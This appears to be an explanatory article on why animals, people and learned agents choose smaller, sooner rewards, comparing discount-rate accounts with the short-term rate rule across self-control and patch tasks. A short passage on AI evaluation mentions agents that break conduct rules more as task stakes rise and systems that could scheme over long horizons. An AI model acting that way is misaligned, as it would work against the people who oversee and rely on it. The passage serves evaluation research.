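# Why Learned Agents Look Short-Sighted: Discount Rates, Choice Rules and How to Tell Them Apart

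## Short-sighted choice and two explanations of it

Intertemporal choice is choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. Economists, psychologists, biologists and machine learning researchers study it, most often by offering a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later. The chooser, or agent, may be an animal, a person or a computer program that acts to obtain rewards. A short-sighted choice is one that gives up a larger total reward for an earlier one. The term describes behaviour and implies no cause. Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, also distinguish behaviour from cause in animals. They treat impulsive choice as the behaviour to explain, and the idea that delay makes a reward worth less as one hypothesis about it.

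Suppose an agent is repeatedly offered a choice between two units of food after 5 seconds and four units after 60 seconds. Whichever it chooses, the next offer comes 90 seconds after the food. The agent always chooses the two units, and collects about 76 units an hour. If it always chose the four units, it would collect 96.

The same amounts and times can be arranged into a different choice. The agent gets two units after 5 seconds without choosing anything. It can then stay another 55 seconds for two more, or leave, wait out the 90 seconds and start again. Whether it leaves depends on why it took the small reward in the original choice, although anyone who considers the agent impatient would expect it to leave.

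### Two discount curves

A reward is what the agent acts to obtain, such as food or money. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, the reward is a number that the program receives after each action. The delay is the time from the choice to the reward. A policy is what a trained agent has learned to do in each situation.

The simplest account of impatience is that each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same number, the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1. A reward of size A at delay d is then worth

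$$V = A\,\gamma^{d}$$

With γ = 0.98 per second, two units 5 seconds away are worth 1.81 and four units 60 seconds away are worth 1.19, so the agent chooses the two units. The discount rate k is the proportional rate at which a reward's weight falls with delay. For this exponential curve, k = −ln γ, or about 2% per second here, so k is constant exactly when γ is.

Designers of reinforcement learning agents choose the discount factor γ themselves. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) describe such agents as impatient by design and say that researchers mostly pick γ for computational convenience. That choice can change which policy is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The best policy takes the 10 if γ is below roughly 0.28 or above roughly 0.72.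 Between those values it takes the other branch, because the 50 is near enough to keep much of its value and the loss one step later is discounted more.

Why would a reward lose a constant share of its weight each second? One answer is risk. If every second carries the same chance of something preventing collection, the chance of still being able to collect after d seconds is γ to the power d, and γ is just the chance of getting through one more second. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out this reading together with a 1998 result by Sozou for an agent that does not know how large the risk is. If its beliefs about the risk follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of collecting is 1/(1 + kd). That gives the other standard curve, the hyperbolic one:

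$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kd}$$

With k = 0.05, the two units are worth 1.60 and the four units 1.00. In the hyperbolic formula, k is the discount rate only at zero delay, and the rate at delay d is k/(1 + kd), which falls as d grows.

That falling rate has a visible consequence. Offer the agent the same two rewards once, but push both of them 120 seconds further away:

| Curve | 2 units, 5 s | 4 units, 60 s | 2 units, 125 s | 4 units, 180 s |
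|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.98 | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.160 | 0.105 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.276 | 0.400 |

On the exponential curve, the extra delay shrinks both values by the same factor, so the agent still takes two units. On the hyperbolic curve, it switches to four, which psychologists call a preference reversal. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, many people would take a million dollars today over 1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose the 1.1 million if the dates were 365 and 366 days away.

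Animals also reverse their preferences, which is why many psychologists prefer the hyperbolic discount curve. Stevens and Stephens argue that this curve describes choices well but explains little, because researchers have to estimate its parameter k from the same choices that k is supposed to account for.

### Two ways to lay out the choice

The standard experiment is the self-control task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger reward later. Each trial begins with a wait, called the inter-trial interval. Both options then appear together, and the agent picks one, which rules out the other for that trial. The agent waits out the chosen option's delay and collects the reward, and then the next inter-trial interval begins.

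In the patch task, the agent chooses after collecting a first reward. The trial again opens with the inter-trial interval, but then only one option appears. The agent waits the short delay, collects the small reward and then decides whether to stay for more or leave and start again elsewhere. The name comes from ecology, where a patch is a clump of food. Stevens and Stephens use the example of a woodpecker that can probe a few crevices in a tree and fly on, or stay and search all the bark. The inter-trial interval represents the flight to the next tree. If the bird stays, it can still leave later.

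To say which choice is better in either task, researchers use the long-term rate, the reward per unit of time over the whole session with all waits counted:

$$\text{long-term rate} = \frac{A}{\text{inter-trial interval} + d}$$

For the agent above, the small option yields 2/(90 + 5) units per second, or 1.26 a minute, and the large one 4/(90 + 60), or 1.60 a minute. In the patch version, always leaving and always staying yield the same two rates. Stephens and Anderson matched the two tasks this way when they first compared them, using blue jays, in 2001.

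The inter-trial interval can change which option is best. If it is cut from 90 seconds to 30, the small option yields 3.43 units a minute and the large one 2.67, so taking the small reward is no longer short-sighted. Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024), in *Pigeons’ (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, point out that the best option depends on the interval in this way in experiments with a fixed interval, although researchers still label the larger reward "self-controlled". Other experimenters add an extra wait after the small reward so that every trial lasts equally long. The larger reward is then always the better option, provided the animal takes the extra wait into account. In Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden’s *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*, monkeys apparently did not, so the task may never have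 measured discounting.

### A fixed rate or a misplaced rule

The question grew out of experiments in which animals often chose a smaller, sooner reward over a larger, later one. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) cites a review of three self-control experiments in which the later option gave three times as much food. Rats chose it 20% of the time and pigeons 3%. In another experiment, pigeons' impulsive choices earned them about a third of the food they could have had. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* recounts that animals still did not always pick the larger reward when trials were equally long.

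Yet animals often forage well. In many species and habitats, they stay longer in each patch when the journey between patches is longer, as they should if they are maximising their long-term rate of food intake. Starlings and rats look impulsive in self-control tasks, but other starlings and rats have foraged close to optimally in at least some patch experiments. It is odd that natural selection would produce animals that manage their time well when foraging but badly in self-control tasks.

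In the discount-rate explanation, the agent discounts the future at the same constant rate in every task. Its choices may still differ between tasks because the delays differ. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Wispinski, Butcher and Mathewson, 2022) gives an example with artificial agents, which came close to optimal foraging in a patch task once the optimum accounted for their discounting.

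The learned-rule explanation is that the agent follows a rule that works well in the kinds of choice that shaped it, and the self-control task is a different kind. Stephens, Kerr and Fernández-Juricic (2004), in *Impulsiveness without discounting*, call this the ecological rationality hypothesis. The usual candidate is the short-term rate rule, which picks the option with the most reward per unit of time up to the next reward and ignores what follows. Fawcett et al. argue that animals seldom meet anything like the self-control task in nature, so researchers should look for rules that suit realistic settings and then see how those rules behave when two options appear side by side. Choices come closer to the best long-term rate in a patch task than in a matched self-control task, and this finding, called the patch effect, is consistent with the explanation. Stevens and Stephens add that the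 hypothesis is compatible with discounting but does not require it.

The agent that always took two units should stay in the patch version under either explanation. Staying brings the next two units in 55 seconds, and leaving brings them in 95. If the agent discounts at a constant rate, it should stay because any γ between 0 and 1 favours the earlier delivery of equal amounts. If it follows the short-term rate rule, it should stay because two units in 55 seconds is the better rate. So the tester was wrong to expect an impatient agent to leave, and seeing the agent stay would not show which explanation is right. Carter and colleagues concede the same about their human data. Standard discounting predicts the patch effect for some combinations of delays, though they think their participants discounted too gently for that explanation to apply.

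The two explanations make different predictions if both rewards in a one-off choice are delayed by a further 120 seconds. An agent with a constant discount rate still takes two units, while the short-term rate rule now favours four (4/180 is more than 2/125). However, a switch to the larger reward doesn't establish that an agent follows the short-term rate rule, because a hyperbolic discounter switches as well. In a repeated task, so can an agent that applies a constant γ to the whole stream of future trials. With γ = 0.99 and the 90-second interval, the stream of small rewards is worth more in the original task, but the stream of large ones is worth more after the extra delay. With γ = 0.98 the switch disappears. Stevens and Stephens report this as a general difficulty for such models, because discounting steep enough to match how strongly animals prefer the early reward is too steep to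 produce the switch.

### What a discount rate means for a trained policy

A trained policy is always a rule of some kind that takes in a situation and outputs an action or probabilities of actions. The designer's γ shaped the policy during training, but the finished program need not multiply any reward by γ. Asking whether an agent has a discount rate or follows a rule therefore doesn't quite fit artificial agents. A tester can instead check whether the policy behaves as if one discount rate held across tasks.

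In a one-off choice, taking two units after 5 seconds over four after 60 is consistent with any γ below about 0.9875. Taking the four units when both delays are 120 seconds longer requires a γ above that value, so no single constant γ is consistent with a policy that makes both choices.

A policy that takes the two units both times passes this check, but its γ could still be 0.98 or 0.5. A quantity is identified only when the observed choices narrow it to one value, so γ is not identified here. Tannira and Bettencourt describe measured discount rates in general as poorly identified and as weak predictors of behaviour outside the laboratory. They show that part of the problem is that slower growth in the reward with waiting produces the same choices as faster discounting.

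A similar problem arises in choices that involve no delay. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) compares two kinds of agent that weigh success at a task against proper conduct. The first applies the same weights whatever the stakes, so if it gives the task any weight, it breaks the rules more often as the task stakes rise. The second averages over past situations that it treats as similar. If its judgment of similarity does not depend on the task stakes, it breaks the rules equally often however high they are. An evaluator can tell the two apart by varying only the task stakes while holding the agent's history and the conduct stakes fixed.

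A tester who treats an AI system's impatience as a fixed trait will predict that it persists in deployment. That prediction is sound if one discount rate governs the system's choices. But if the impatience came from applying a choice rule to an unfamiliar layout, the system may wait readily when its work consists of decisions to stay or leave. There is some reason to doubt that test results carry over. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found that preferences estimated from standard economic tests did not consistently predict how language models acted in three games that set individual against collective interests. Those preferences concerned payoffs, inequality and the environment rather than time, so the result is only suggestive here.

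Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* that language models' preferences between sooner and later outcomes are unstable across contexts. They also note that a short-sighted system poses different risks from one that can scheme over long horizons. A developer who measures a model's impatience in only one task and relies on the result could therefore guard against the wrong risks.

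## How a rule that looks only to the next reward can be right in one task and wrong in another

Under the short-term rate rule, an agent takes the option with the highest

$$\text{short-term rate} = \frac{\text{next reward}}{\text{time from the choice to the next reward}}$$

A rule that looks only to the next reward has no discount rate. In 2001 Stephens and Anderson noticed that an agent following this rule would earn the best long-term reward rate in their patch task, but often not in the matched self-control task.

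### One example in both tasks

Carter and colleagues gave people both tasks with payments of 25 and 50 cents. In one setting, the 25 cents came after 5 seconds, the 50 cents came after 60 seconds, and the inter-trial interval was 90 seconds.

In the self-control task, 25 cents in 5 seconds is 300 cents a minute, and 50 cents in 60 seconds is 50 cents a minute, so an agent following the rule takes the 25 cents. But each trial also includes the 90-second interval, so the agent earns 25 cents every 95 seconds, or 15.8 cents a minute. If it always took the 50 cents, it would earn 20 cents a minute, so following the rule loses it about a fifth of its possible income.

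In the patch task, the agent collects the first 25 cents without choosing. If it stays, another 25 cents arrives in 55 seconds, a rate of 27.3 cents a minute. If it leaves, the next 25 cents arrives after the 90-second interval and the 5-second delay, a rate of 15.8 cents a minute. The agent therefore stays, which is the right choice in this task.

| Cents per minute | 25 cents, or leave | 50 cents, or stay | Better option |
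|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term rate, self-control task | 300 | 50 | 25 cents |
| Short-term rate, patch task | 15.8 | 27.3 | Stay |
| Long-term rate, both tasks | 15.8 | 20 | 50 cents, or stay |

In the self-control task, an agent that looks only to the next reward ignores the inter-trial interval, because one interval ends before the choice and the next begins only after the reward. In the patch task, leaving starts the interval at once, so the same agent counts it as part of the wait for its next reward.

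With these amounts and delays, the 50 cents gives the better long-term rate whenever the interval is longer than 50 seconds. In the patch task, an agent following the rule also switches from leaving to staying at exactly 50 seconds. In the self-control task, it takes the 25 cents whatever the interval, which is the right choice when the interval is shorter than 50 seconds and the wrong one when it is longer.

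The rule therefore fails in only some self-control tasks. Carter and colleagues used eight combinations of delays and intervals. An agent following the rule would pick the worse option with two of them in the self-control task and with none in the patch task. With one of those two, the mistake would cost the agent less than a cent a minute.

### Why the rule is exact in the patch task

Suppose a short visit to a patch yields an amount A₁ and takes a time T₁, which includes the inter-trial interval. Staying adds an amount A₂ and takes a further time T₂. An agent that always stays earns A₁ + A₂ every T₁ + T₂, and this rate is an average of two others:

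$$\frac{A_1+A_2}{T_1+T_2}=\frac{T_1}{T_1+T_2}\cdot\frac{A_1}{T_1}+\frac{T_2}{T_1+T_2}\cdot\frac{A_2}{T_2}$$

Because the two weights are positive and add up to 1, the rate for the long visit must lie between the rate for the short visit, A₁/T₁, and the rate for the extra wait, A₂/T₂. If the extra wait yields reward at a higher rate than the short visit, the long visit's rate is also higher than the short visit's, so the agent should stay. The agent should leave if the extra wait's rate is lower, and if the two rates are equal, the choice makes no difference.

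An agent following the rule also compares these two rates, because A₂/T₂ is its short-term rate for staying and A₁/T₁ is its short-term rate for leaving. It reaches the same answer as an agent that compares long-term rates. In the example, the weights are 95/150 and 55/150, and the weighted average of 15.8 and 27.3 is 20.

The proof doesn't carry over to the self-control task because a 90-second wait follows every payment, so the agent can't keep earning 300 cents a minute.

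For the rule to be exactly right, each patch must also offer only one decision to stay or leave. Experimental patches like those of Stephens and Anderson meet this condition because they never give more than two rewards. Suppose instead that a third 25 cents were available after another 80 seconds. Waiting for it would earn 18.8 cents a minute, against 15.8 for leaving, so an agent following the rule would stay again. But collecting all three payments takes 230 seconds and earns 19.6 cents a minute, while leaving after two would have earned 20. The agent stays too long because it counts only the first payment in the next patch when it values leaving, and ignores the second, which comes after a shorter wait.

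Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, use the weighted average more generally, for any activity that an agent can accept or forgo. To explain why animals forage well but choose impatiently between two options, they propose that animals give too little weight to the time they spend outside an activity. For an activity with reward A and duration d, they derive the value

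$$V=(A-r\,d)\cdot\frac{T}{T+d}$$

where T is the time spent outside the activity each time round and r is the reward rate during that time. An agent should accept the activity if V is positive. The fraction on the right is always positive, so misjudging it cannot change that decision. In the patch example, staying is worth 25 − 14.5 = 10.5 cents before the fraction applies, and the agent stays whatever fraction it uses.

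In a choice between two options, the fraction matters. The inter-trial interval in the self-control task pays nothing, so r is zero, and the two options are worth 23.7 and 30 cents. An agent that counts the 90 seconds as only 30 values the options at 21.4 and 16.7 cents, so it takes the smaller payment. As the weight it gives the interval approaches zero, its choices become those of the short-term rate rule.

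This explanation works only if the agent knows the reward rate outside the activity but underweights the time it spends there. An agent in the patch task that merely believed the interval lasted 30 seconds would expect 43 cents a minute from leaving, so it would leave.

### The 2004 model

The proof shows that a short-sighted rule can be harmless in a patch task with two deliveries. Stephens and colleagues went further in 2004 and argued that natural selection could favour such a rule over a far-sighted one, without any discounting. In their model, the rule's advantage comes from the way natural choices are laid out and the limits of an animal's sense of time.

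They call the layout of natural choices a foreground–background structure. The background is the animal's default way of foraging, which brings in a steady stream of food. Now and then the animal meets something it could exploit, the foreground, and either carries on as before or takes the item and then returns to the background. Staying in a patch is a foreground option, and leaving to look for another is the background. Stevens and Stephens suggest that decisions about which prey to eat or which mate to accept also have this structure. Because the background is part of both options, the animal loses little by ignoring what happens after the next reward.

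A rule that looks only to the next reward has an advantage in timing because of Weber's law, which says that errors in judging a duration grow in proportion to the duration. Stevens and Stephens give the example of 3 and 5 seconds, which are easy to tell apart. If an 8-second interval is added to each, the animal has to tell 11 seconds from 13, which is harder. An agent that counts all the waits therefore compares longer durations, which it judges less accurately.

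Suppose an agent in the 25- and 50-cent patch task judges amounts perfectly but makes independent timing errors with a standard deviation of 15% of each duration. If it follows the short-term rule, it compares 55 seconds with 95 and misjudges which is shorter less than 1% of the time. If it compares long-term rates, it has to judge whether 150 seconds is less than twice 95, and it gets this wrong about 14% of the time. Both rules would lead to the right choice if timing were accurate, but with these errors an agent earns more by following the short-term rule.

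That advantage depends on the far-sighted agent timing the whole 150-second visit as one stretch. If it timed the 95 and the 55 seconds separately and added them, its comparison would reduce to 95 against 55, and it would make no more errors than the agent that looks only to the next reward. In the self-control version, precision doesn't help, because an agent following the rule compares the wrong durations. There the rule can beat a noisy long-term comparison only when the interval makes little difference to which option is better.

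In the model Stephens and colleagues used, these results depended much more on the layout of the choices that shaped the animal than on discounting, the loss of value with delay. Impulsive rules were optimal in a simple foreground–background choice with no discounting. In binary choice, where one option excludes the other, they found nothing comparable even under strong discounting. This is a problem for the usual explanation, which takes impulsive choices in a binary laboratory task as a sign that delay makes food less valuable in nature.

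The argument depends on binary choices being rare in nature. If they were common, the rule would often cost animals food, as it costs the agent a fifth of its income in the self-control example. Fawcett, McNamara and Houston, in *When is it adaptive to be patient?*, went through proposed natural equivalents of the self-control task and found that they differ from it:

- An animal that leaves unripe fruit for later can feed elsewhere in the meantime, and the wait lasts days or weeks instead of seconds.
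- Cracking a nut delays the food, but there is often no smaller, quicker meal on offer at the same moment.
- A bird that hides a seed for winter gets the same seed later, or slightly less once it has spent energy digging it up.

The list supports the assumption, although it is a survey of plausible cases and not a count of how often animals meet them.

The argument also requires animals to keep using the rule in the laboratory, even after it has lost them food over many trials. And it requires them to treat the inter-trial interval and the first delay as a single wait in the patch task, although they seem to ignore the interval in self-control tasks. Stevens and Stephens call this a bold claim, and a later experiment with jays tested it directly.

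A more basic objection to the short-term rate rule is that it cannot be right at very short delays, although at longer ones it and the hyperbolic formula make similar predictions. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* points out that, in a self-control task, ranking options by long-term rate is the same as ranking them by the hyperbolic formula with k equal to 1 divided by the inter-trial interval. For a 90-second interval, k would be about 0.011 per second, which is too low for an agent to take the 25 cents, since that requires a k above 0.02. The short-term rate rule corresponds to an infinite k, because dividing by a delay of zero makes any immediate reward better than any delayed one, but discounting experiments always find a finite k.

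### Losing the reward while waiting

The traditional alternative explanation is that an animal may lose the reward while it waits. A competitor may steal the food, or a predator may end the meal. If the risk of loss is a constant h per second, the reward's value falls exponentially with delay, as A·e^(−hd).

The risk of loss can justify taking 25 cents over 50 in a one-off choice only if h exceeds 1.26% per second, which means at least a 53% chance of losing the reward in each minute of waiting. Carter and colleagues cite an estimate that food lost 75% of its value for pigeons in the first second of delay. If the risk of loss were the whole cause, pigeons would have to lose three meals in four during a one-second wait. Stevens and Stephens acknowledge that hardly anyone has measured interruption rates in the wild, but they doubt that the rates are nearly high enough. Experiments that deliberately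 interrupted animals and people also failed to produce the extra impatience that this account predicts.

In a one-off choice, a constant hazard also can't explain why preferences reverse when both rewards move further away, but an unknown hazard can. A wait that passes without interruption is evidence that interruptions are rare, so an animal can reasonably discount later seconds less than earlier ones. Fawcett and colleagues warn against confusing these reversals with a change of mind during the wait. An animal that can see that both rewards are still there has learned something and may have good reason to switch, but one that can't see them should keep to its original choice because it has learned nothing new.

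### Lost opportunities elsewhere

An animal that waits may also miss food it could have found elsewhere. Fawcett and colleagues add this opportunity cost to the hazard. If the animal could otherwise gain food at a background rate b, it should choose the option with the highest value of

$$A\,e^{-hd}-b\,d$$

With no hazard, the smaller payment in the example is the better one-off choice if b is above 27.3 cents a minute. The agent is deciding whether an extra 25 cents is worth another 55 seconds, which is the same comparison as in the patch task.

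In a repeated task, b is the long-term rate that the agent earns from the choices themselves, rather than a figure set outside the task, and here it can't exceed 20 cents a minute. An agent that calculates its opportunity cost correctly therefore takes the 50 cents. Opportunity cost explains an impulsive choice in this task only if the agent overestimates what it could earn by moving on, perhaps because it evolved in a richer environment.

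For one-off choices, the account predicts a switch in the opposite direction from the one animals and people usually show. Suppose the hazard is 0.5% per second and the background rate is 6 cents a minute. The agent should take the 50 cents. If both payments are delayed by another five minutes, it should take the 25 cents, because it will probably lose either payment before it arrives, waiting costs more than either is likely to bring, and the smaller one lets it leave sooner. In Fawcett and colleagues' models, the usual switch from small to large appears when the choice repeats, but those models then predict that doubling both rewards makes no difference. People usually discount larger sums less, which fits the one-off model. No single version fits all of the findings, and Fawcett and colleagues suggest adding limits such as errors in timing.

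### A limited memory of past rewards

A third possibility is that animals do try to maximise their reward rate, but judge it over a limited period. Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2014), in *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*, propose that an animal remembers its average reward rate p over a past window of length W. It then chooses the option that gives the highest rate over that window and the coming delay together:

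$$\frac{pW+A}{W+d}$$

The immediate reward that would be worth just as much is

$$V=\frac{A-p\,d}{1+d/W}$$

The subtraction in the numerator is the opportunity cost. The denominator is the hyperbolic one, with k equal to 1/W, so a shorter memory means steeper discounting. According to the paper, the memory window should be limited because conditions change, remembering everything would take too much computation, and an animal can't go 100 days without food even if a huge meal is waiting at the end.

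An agent can earn more by remembering past rewards. In one example, an agent sometimes has a chance to earn $5, but on this trial it must either wait 100 seconds for 10 cents or pay one cent after a second. Paying the cent is better because a chance at the $5 may come along sooner. An agent that follows an ordinary discounting model takes the 10 cents, because the model includes no estimate of what else the agent could be earning. In a simulation of this task, an agent that remembered its whole history earned over ten times as much as agents that followed ordinary discounting models.

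If the agent has been taking the smaller payment in the 25- and 50-cent self-control task, p is 15.8 cents a minute. It will keep taking that payment if its window is shorter than about 119 seconds, and switch to the 50 cents if the window is longer. In the patch task, it stays whatever the length of its window, because both options bring 25 cents and staying brings it sooner. With a window close to zero, the agent ranks options as the short-term rate rule does, so the rule is an extreme case of this theory. A window longer than zero keeps k finite.

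| Account | The agent maximises | It takes 25 cents over 50 if | Same long delay added to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term rate rule | A/d | Always | Switches to 50 cents |
| Constant hazard, one-off choice | A·e^(−hd) | h is above 1.26% per second | No switch |
| Hazard and lost opportunities, one-off choice | A·e^(−hd) − bd | b is above 27.3 cents a minute (with no hazard) | Can switch to 25 cents |
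| Limited memory | (A − pd)/(1 + d/W) | W is below 119 seconds (with p at 15.8 cents a minute) | Switches to 50 cents |

The inter-trial interval has no effect on a self-control choice under the short-term rate rule, but it does under the limited-memory theory, because a longer interval lowers the past reward rate and the agent gives up less by waiting. With an interval of 300 seconds, the agent takes the 25 cents only if its window is shorter than 61 seconds, down from 119, so an agent with a 90-second window would switch to waiting. This prediction fits poorly with Stevens and Stephens's report that the interval has almost no effect on animals in self-control tasks. An animal with a very short window would show little effect, but it would then behave almost as if it followed the rule.

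Namboodiri and colleagues also connect impatience with the perception of time. In their theory, a delay of d seconds feels like d/(1 + d/W), which never exceeds W. When W is 60 seconds, delays of 40 and 50 seconds feel like 24 and 27 seconds. When W is 600 seconds, they feel like 37.5 and 46. Impatient people, who have a smaller W, should therefore find long delays harder to tell apart and stop too early when asked to reproduce one. Earlier experiments had found both patterns. This connection could let researchers estimate W from timing tests instead of from choices.

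## What experiments on animals and people found

### Blue jays

Stephens and Anderson gave blue jays a choice between two food pellets after 5 or 50 seconds and four pellets after 60 or 90 seconds. The interval between trials was 30, 60 or 90 seconds. The jays took the larger reward more often in the patch task than in the matched self-control task, particularly when the short delay was 50 seconds. This was the first evidence for the patch effect. Gomes-Ng and colleagues add that lengthening the interval seemed to shift the jays towards the larger reward, which is the right response, more readily in the patch task.

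An animal following the short-term rate rule would show this pattern, but it should also make the same choice in any task with the same amounts and delays. Stephens and McLinn (2003), in *Choice and context*, tested this with captive jays and a second kind of patch task, in which the larger reward came first. The jay collected four units of food, then either stayed for two more after a short delay or left. If it left, it waited 60 seconds for the next four units, counting both the inter-trial interval and the delay that followed. It therefore chose between two units soon and four units in 60 seconds, the same options as in the self-control task.

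The jays waited for the four units far more often in this patch task than in the self-control task. Stephens and McLinn concluded that their results did not support the idea of one short-term rule for both tasks.

The experiments did confirm one assumption behind the rule, that animals in a patch task treat the inter-trial interval and the delay after it as a single wait. When the experimenters lengthened one part and shortened the other, keeping the total at 60 seconds, the jays' preference did not change.

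However, holding out for the four units sometimes earned a jay less food. A jay that always left would earn four units every 60 seconds, while a jay that always stayed would earn six units in 60 seconds plus the short delay. Staying therefore earns more whenever the short delay is under 30 seconds, even though leaving is the more patient choice. The study is also weak support for the original patch effect. Gomes-Ng and colleagues report that the jays leaned towards the smaller reward about equally in the self-control task and in the patch task where the small reward came first, although Carter and colleagues count the study among those with results similar to the 2001 experiment.

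In 2009 Stephens and Dunlap tested a simpler explanation, that jays might just like getting food twice, as they do when they stay in the patch task. The experimenters split the larger reward in the self-control task into two deliveries, timed exactly as in the patch task. The jays did choose the split reward more often, but only in conditions where it was the worse option. The same jays left the patch when leaving was the better option, even though they then got only one delivery. So jays do seem to like split rewards, but this can't explain why they chose better in the patch task.

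### People

Carter and colleagues tested students, who kept the money they earned. In one experiment, 216 students walked between computer stations to collect their rewards. In the other, 163 students stayed seated at one screen. Each student made ten choices in each task, under one of the eight combinations of delays and intervals.

The analysis related the odds of taking 50 cents to how much more it earned per minute than 25 cents. When both options earned the same, students in the self-control task still favoured the 50 cents by about 2.2 to 1. Each extra cent per minute in its favour raised the odds by 6%. In the patch task, each cent raised them by a further 4% among the walking students and 5% among the seated ones, so choices tracked the long-term rate more closely there. These percentages look tiny, but they compound:

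| Advantage of 50 cents, per minute | Walking, self-control | Walking, patch | Seated, self-control | Seated, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5 cents | 84% | 93% | 83% | 91% |
| 4.2 cents | 74% | 84% | 74% | 79% |
| −9.6 cents | 56% | 60% | 57% | 49% |
| −17.9 cents | 44% | 40% | 45% | 29% |

The table shows the fitted chance that a typical student takes the 50 cents. Where the 50 cents was better, the patch task raised that chance by a statistically reliable amount in all six conditions of the walking experiment and four of the six in the seated one. Where the 25 cents was better, no difference between the tasks was reliable, although the drop from 45% to 29% came close.

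Two programming errors affected the walking experiment. Students who should have had a 90-second interval in the self-control task had 30 seconds instead, and some students in the patch task were told to collect the wrong colour of reward first. The shorter interval is more worrying because, in two of the four conditions it affected, it made the 25 cents the better choice in the self-control task while the 50 cents remained better in the patch task. Carter and colleagues' supplementary analyses suggest that neither error changed the outcome. The seated experiment is still safer to rely on, but its patch effect is weaker.

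The students did not follow the short-term rate rule either. If they had, the interval would have made no difference in the self-control task. With delays of 5 and 60 seconds, the seated students took the 50 cents about 74% of the time when the interval was 90 seconds, and about 57% when it was 30. The difference also counts against ordinary discounting, in which only the delay before the reward matters. The experimenters assigned students to the two intervals at random, so the groups are unlikely to have had very different discount rates.

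The students may have tended to choose the 50 cents because they worked out that sessions ended after a fixed number of trials, although they had been told that sessions would last 90 minutes. With the number of trials fixed, they would earn most by taking the 50 cents every time.

Seinstra, Sellitto and Kalenscher (2017), in *Rate maximization and hyperbolic discounting in human experiential intertemporal decision making*, removed that incentive by fixing the duration of each block of trials and telling participants it was fixed. The 81 people whose choices they analysed chose between 5 euro cents after 3 or 9 seconds and 10 cents after 5 to 31 seconds. The 10-cent option gave the higher long-term rate of reward in four of the six blocks, and the 5-cent option did in the other two.

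The patch effect did not appear. In the self-control task, the median participant took the better option 64% of the time and earned €6.70, compared with 60% and €6.13 in the patch task. Both differences were statistically reliable. In both tasks, a model in which people maximise their long-term rate fitted the choices better than hyperbolic discounting did. People with steeper fitted discounting made somewhat better choices, because many of the others were too patient in the blocks where taking the 5 cents earned more.

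So the evidence for a patch effect in people is mixed. The conflict could be due to how sessions ended or to the delays, which ran up to 90 seconds in Carter and colleagues' experiments.

### A bias to stay

In the original patch task, an animal that prefers to stay where it has just found food will look patient. In 2024, Gomes-Ng and colleagues gave six pigeons the self-control task and both patch tasks, which let them check for this. The small reward was two servings of grain after 5, 30 or 55 seconds, and the large reward was four servings after 60 seconds. The inter-trial interval was 40 seconds.

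| Task | Better choice at 5 s | At 30 s | At 55 s | What pigeons preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control | Small | Large | Large | Small |
| Patch, small reward first | Leave | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Patch, large reward first | Stay | No difference | Leave | Stay |

In both patch tasks, the pigeons stayed in the patch whether or not staying was the better choice, except for one bird in the middle row. With only the self-control task and the original patch task, the experiment would have looked like another case of animals choosing more patiently in a patch.

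Some of these choices make no sense under any account based on amounts and delays. When the small reward came first after 5 seconds, a pigeon would get its next two servings in 45 seconds if it left and 55 seconds if it stayed. A pigeon that discounted delayed rewards should leave, and so should one that followed the short-term rate rule. In an extra condition of the other patch task, the pigeons stayed even though leaving brought four servings in 60 seconds and staying brought only two.

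Gomes-Ng and colleagues offer two reasons. Pigeons eat grain, which tends to lie in clumps, so it usually makes sense for them to stay near food they have found. Blue jays hide food in many scattered places and may not have this habit. The apparatus may also have discouraged the pigeons from leaving, because pecking the "leave" key immediately switched on a light that meant 40 seconds without food. In Stephens and McLinn's study, the jays started the interval themselves by hopping onto a perch, so no such signal directly followed their decision to leave.

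A bias to stay can't fully explain the choices of the jays, which left when leaving earned them more. It could explain part of the result for Carter and colleagues' students, who never reliably preferred to leave. When both options earned the same, the patch task raised the odds of taking the full 50 cents by 64% among students who had to walk away from the patch. Among seated students it raised them by 12%, not a statistically reliable increase. But a constant bias would raise the odds equally whatever the difference in earnings, whereas the students' extra willingness to stay grew with the amount they gained by staying.

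### The wait after a reward

A third explanation is that the animals misjudge how the self-control task works, rather than discounting steeply or following a short-sighted rule. In the version Blanchard and colleagues gave monkeys in 2013, the delay before the reward and the wait after it always added up to 6 seconds.

Suppose a monkey can choose between 97 microlitres of fluid after 1 second and 135 after 4. The wait after the reward is 5 seconds for the small one and 2 for the large one, and there is one more second between trials. Each trial therefore takes 7 seconds, so the larger reward is better. Suppose also that the monkey tries to maximise its long-term rate but counts only a quarter of the wait after each reward. It will think the small-reward trial takes 3.25 seconds and the large-reward trial 5.5, which gives 29.8 and 24.5 microlitres a second, so it will take the small reward.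 A researcher who fits the hyperbolic formula to that choice will conclude that the monkey's discount rate, k, is above 0.15 per second, although this monkey does not discount at all.

To test whether real monkeys made this mistake, the experimenters also ran a version with the same wait after either reward, and varied its length between 0 and 10 seconds. A monkey that ignored the wait would have chosen the same way throughout. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* reports that the apparent steepness of discounting clearly depended on the wait, so the monkeys did take it into account. But when the researchers estimated how long the monkeys took the wait to be, the answer was always shorter than the real duration.

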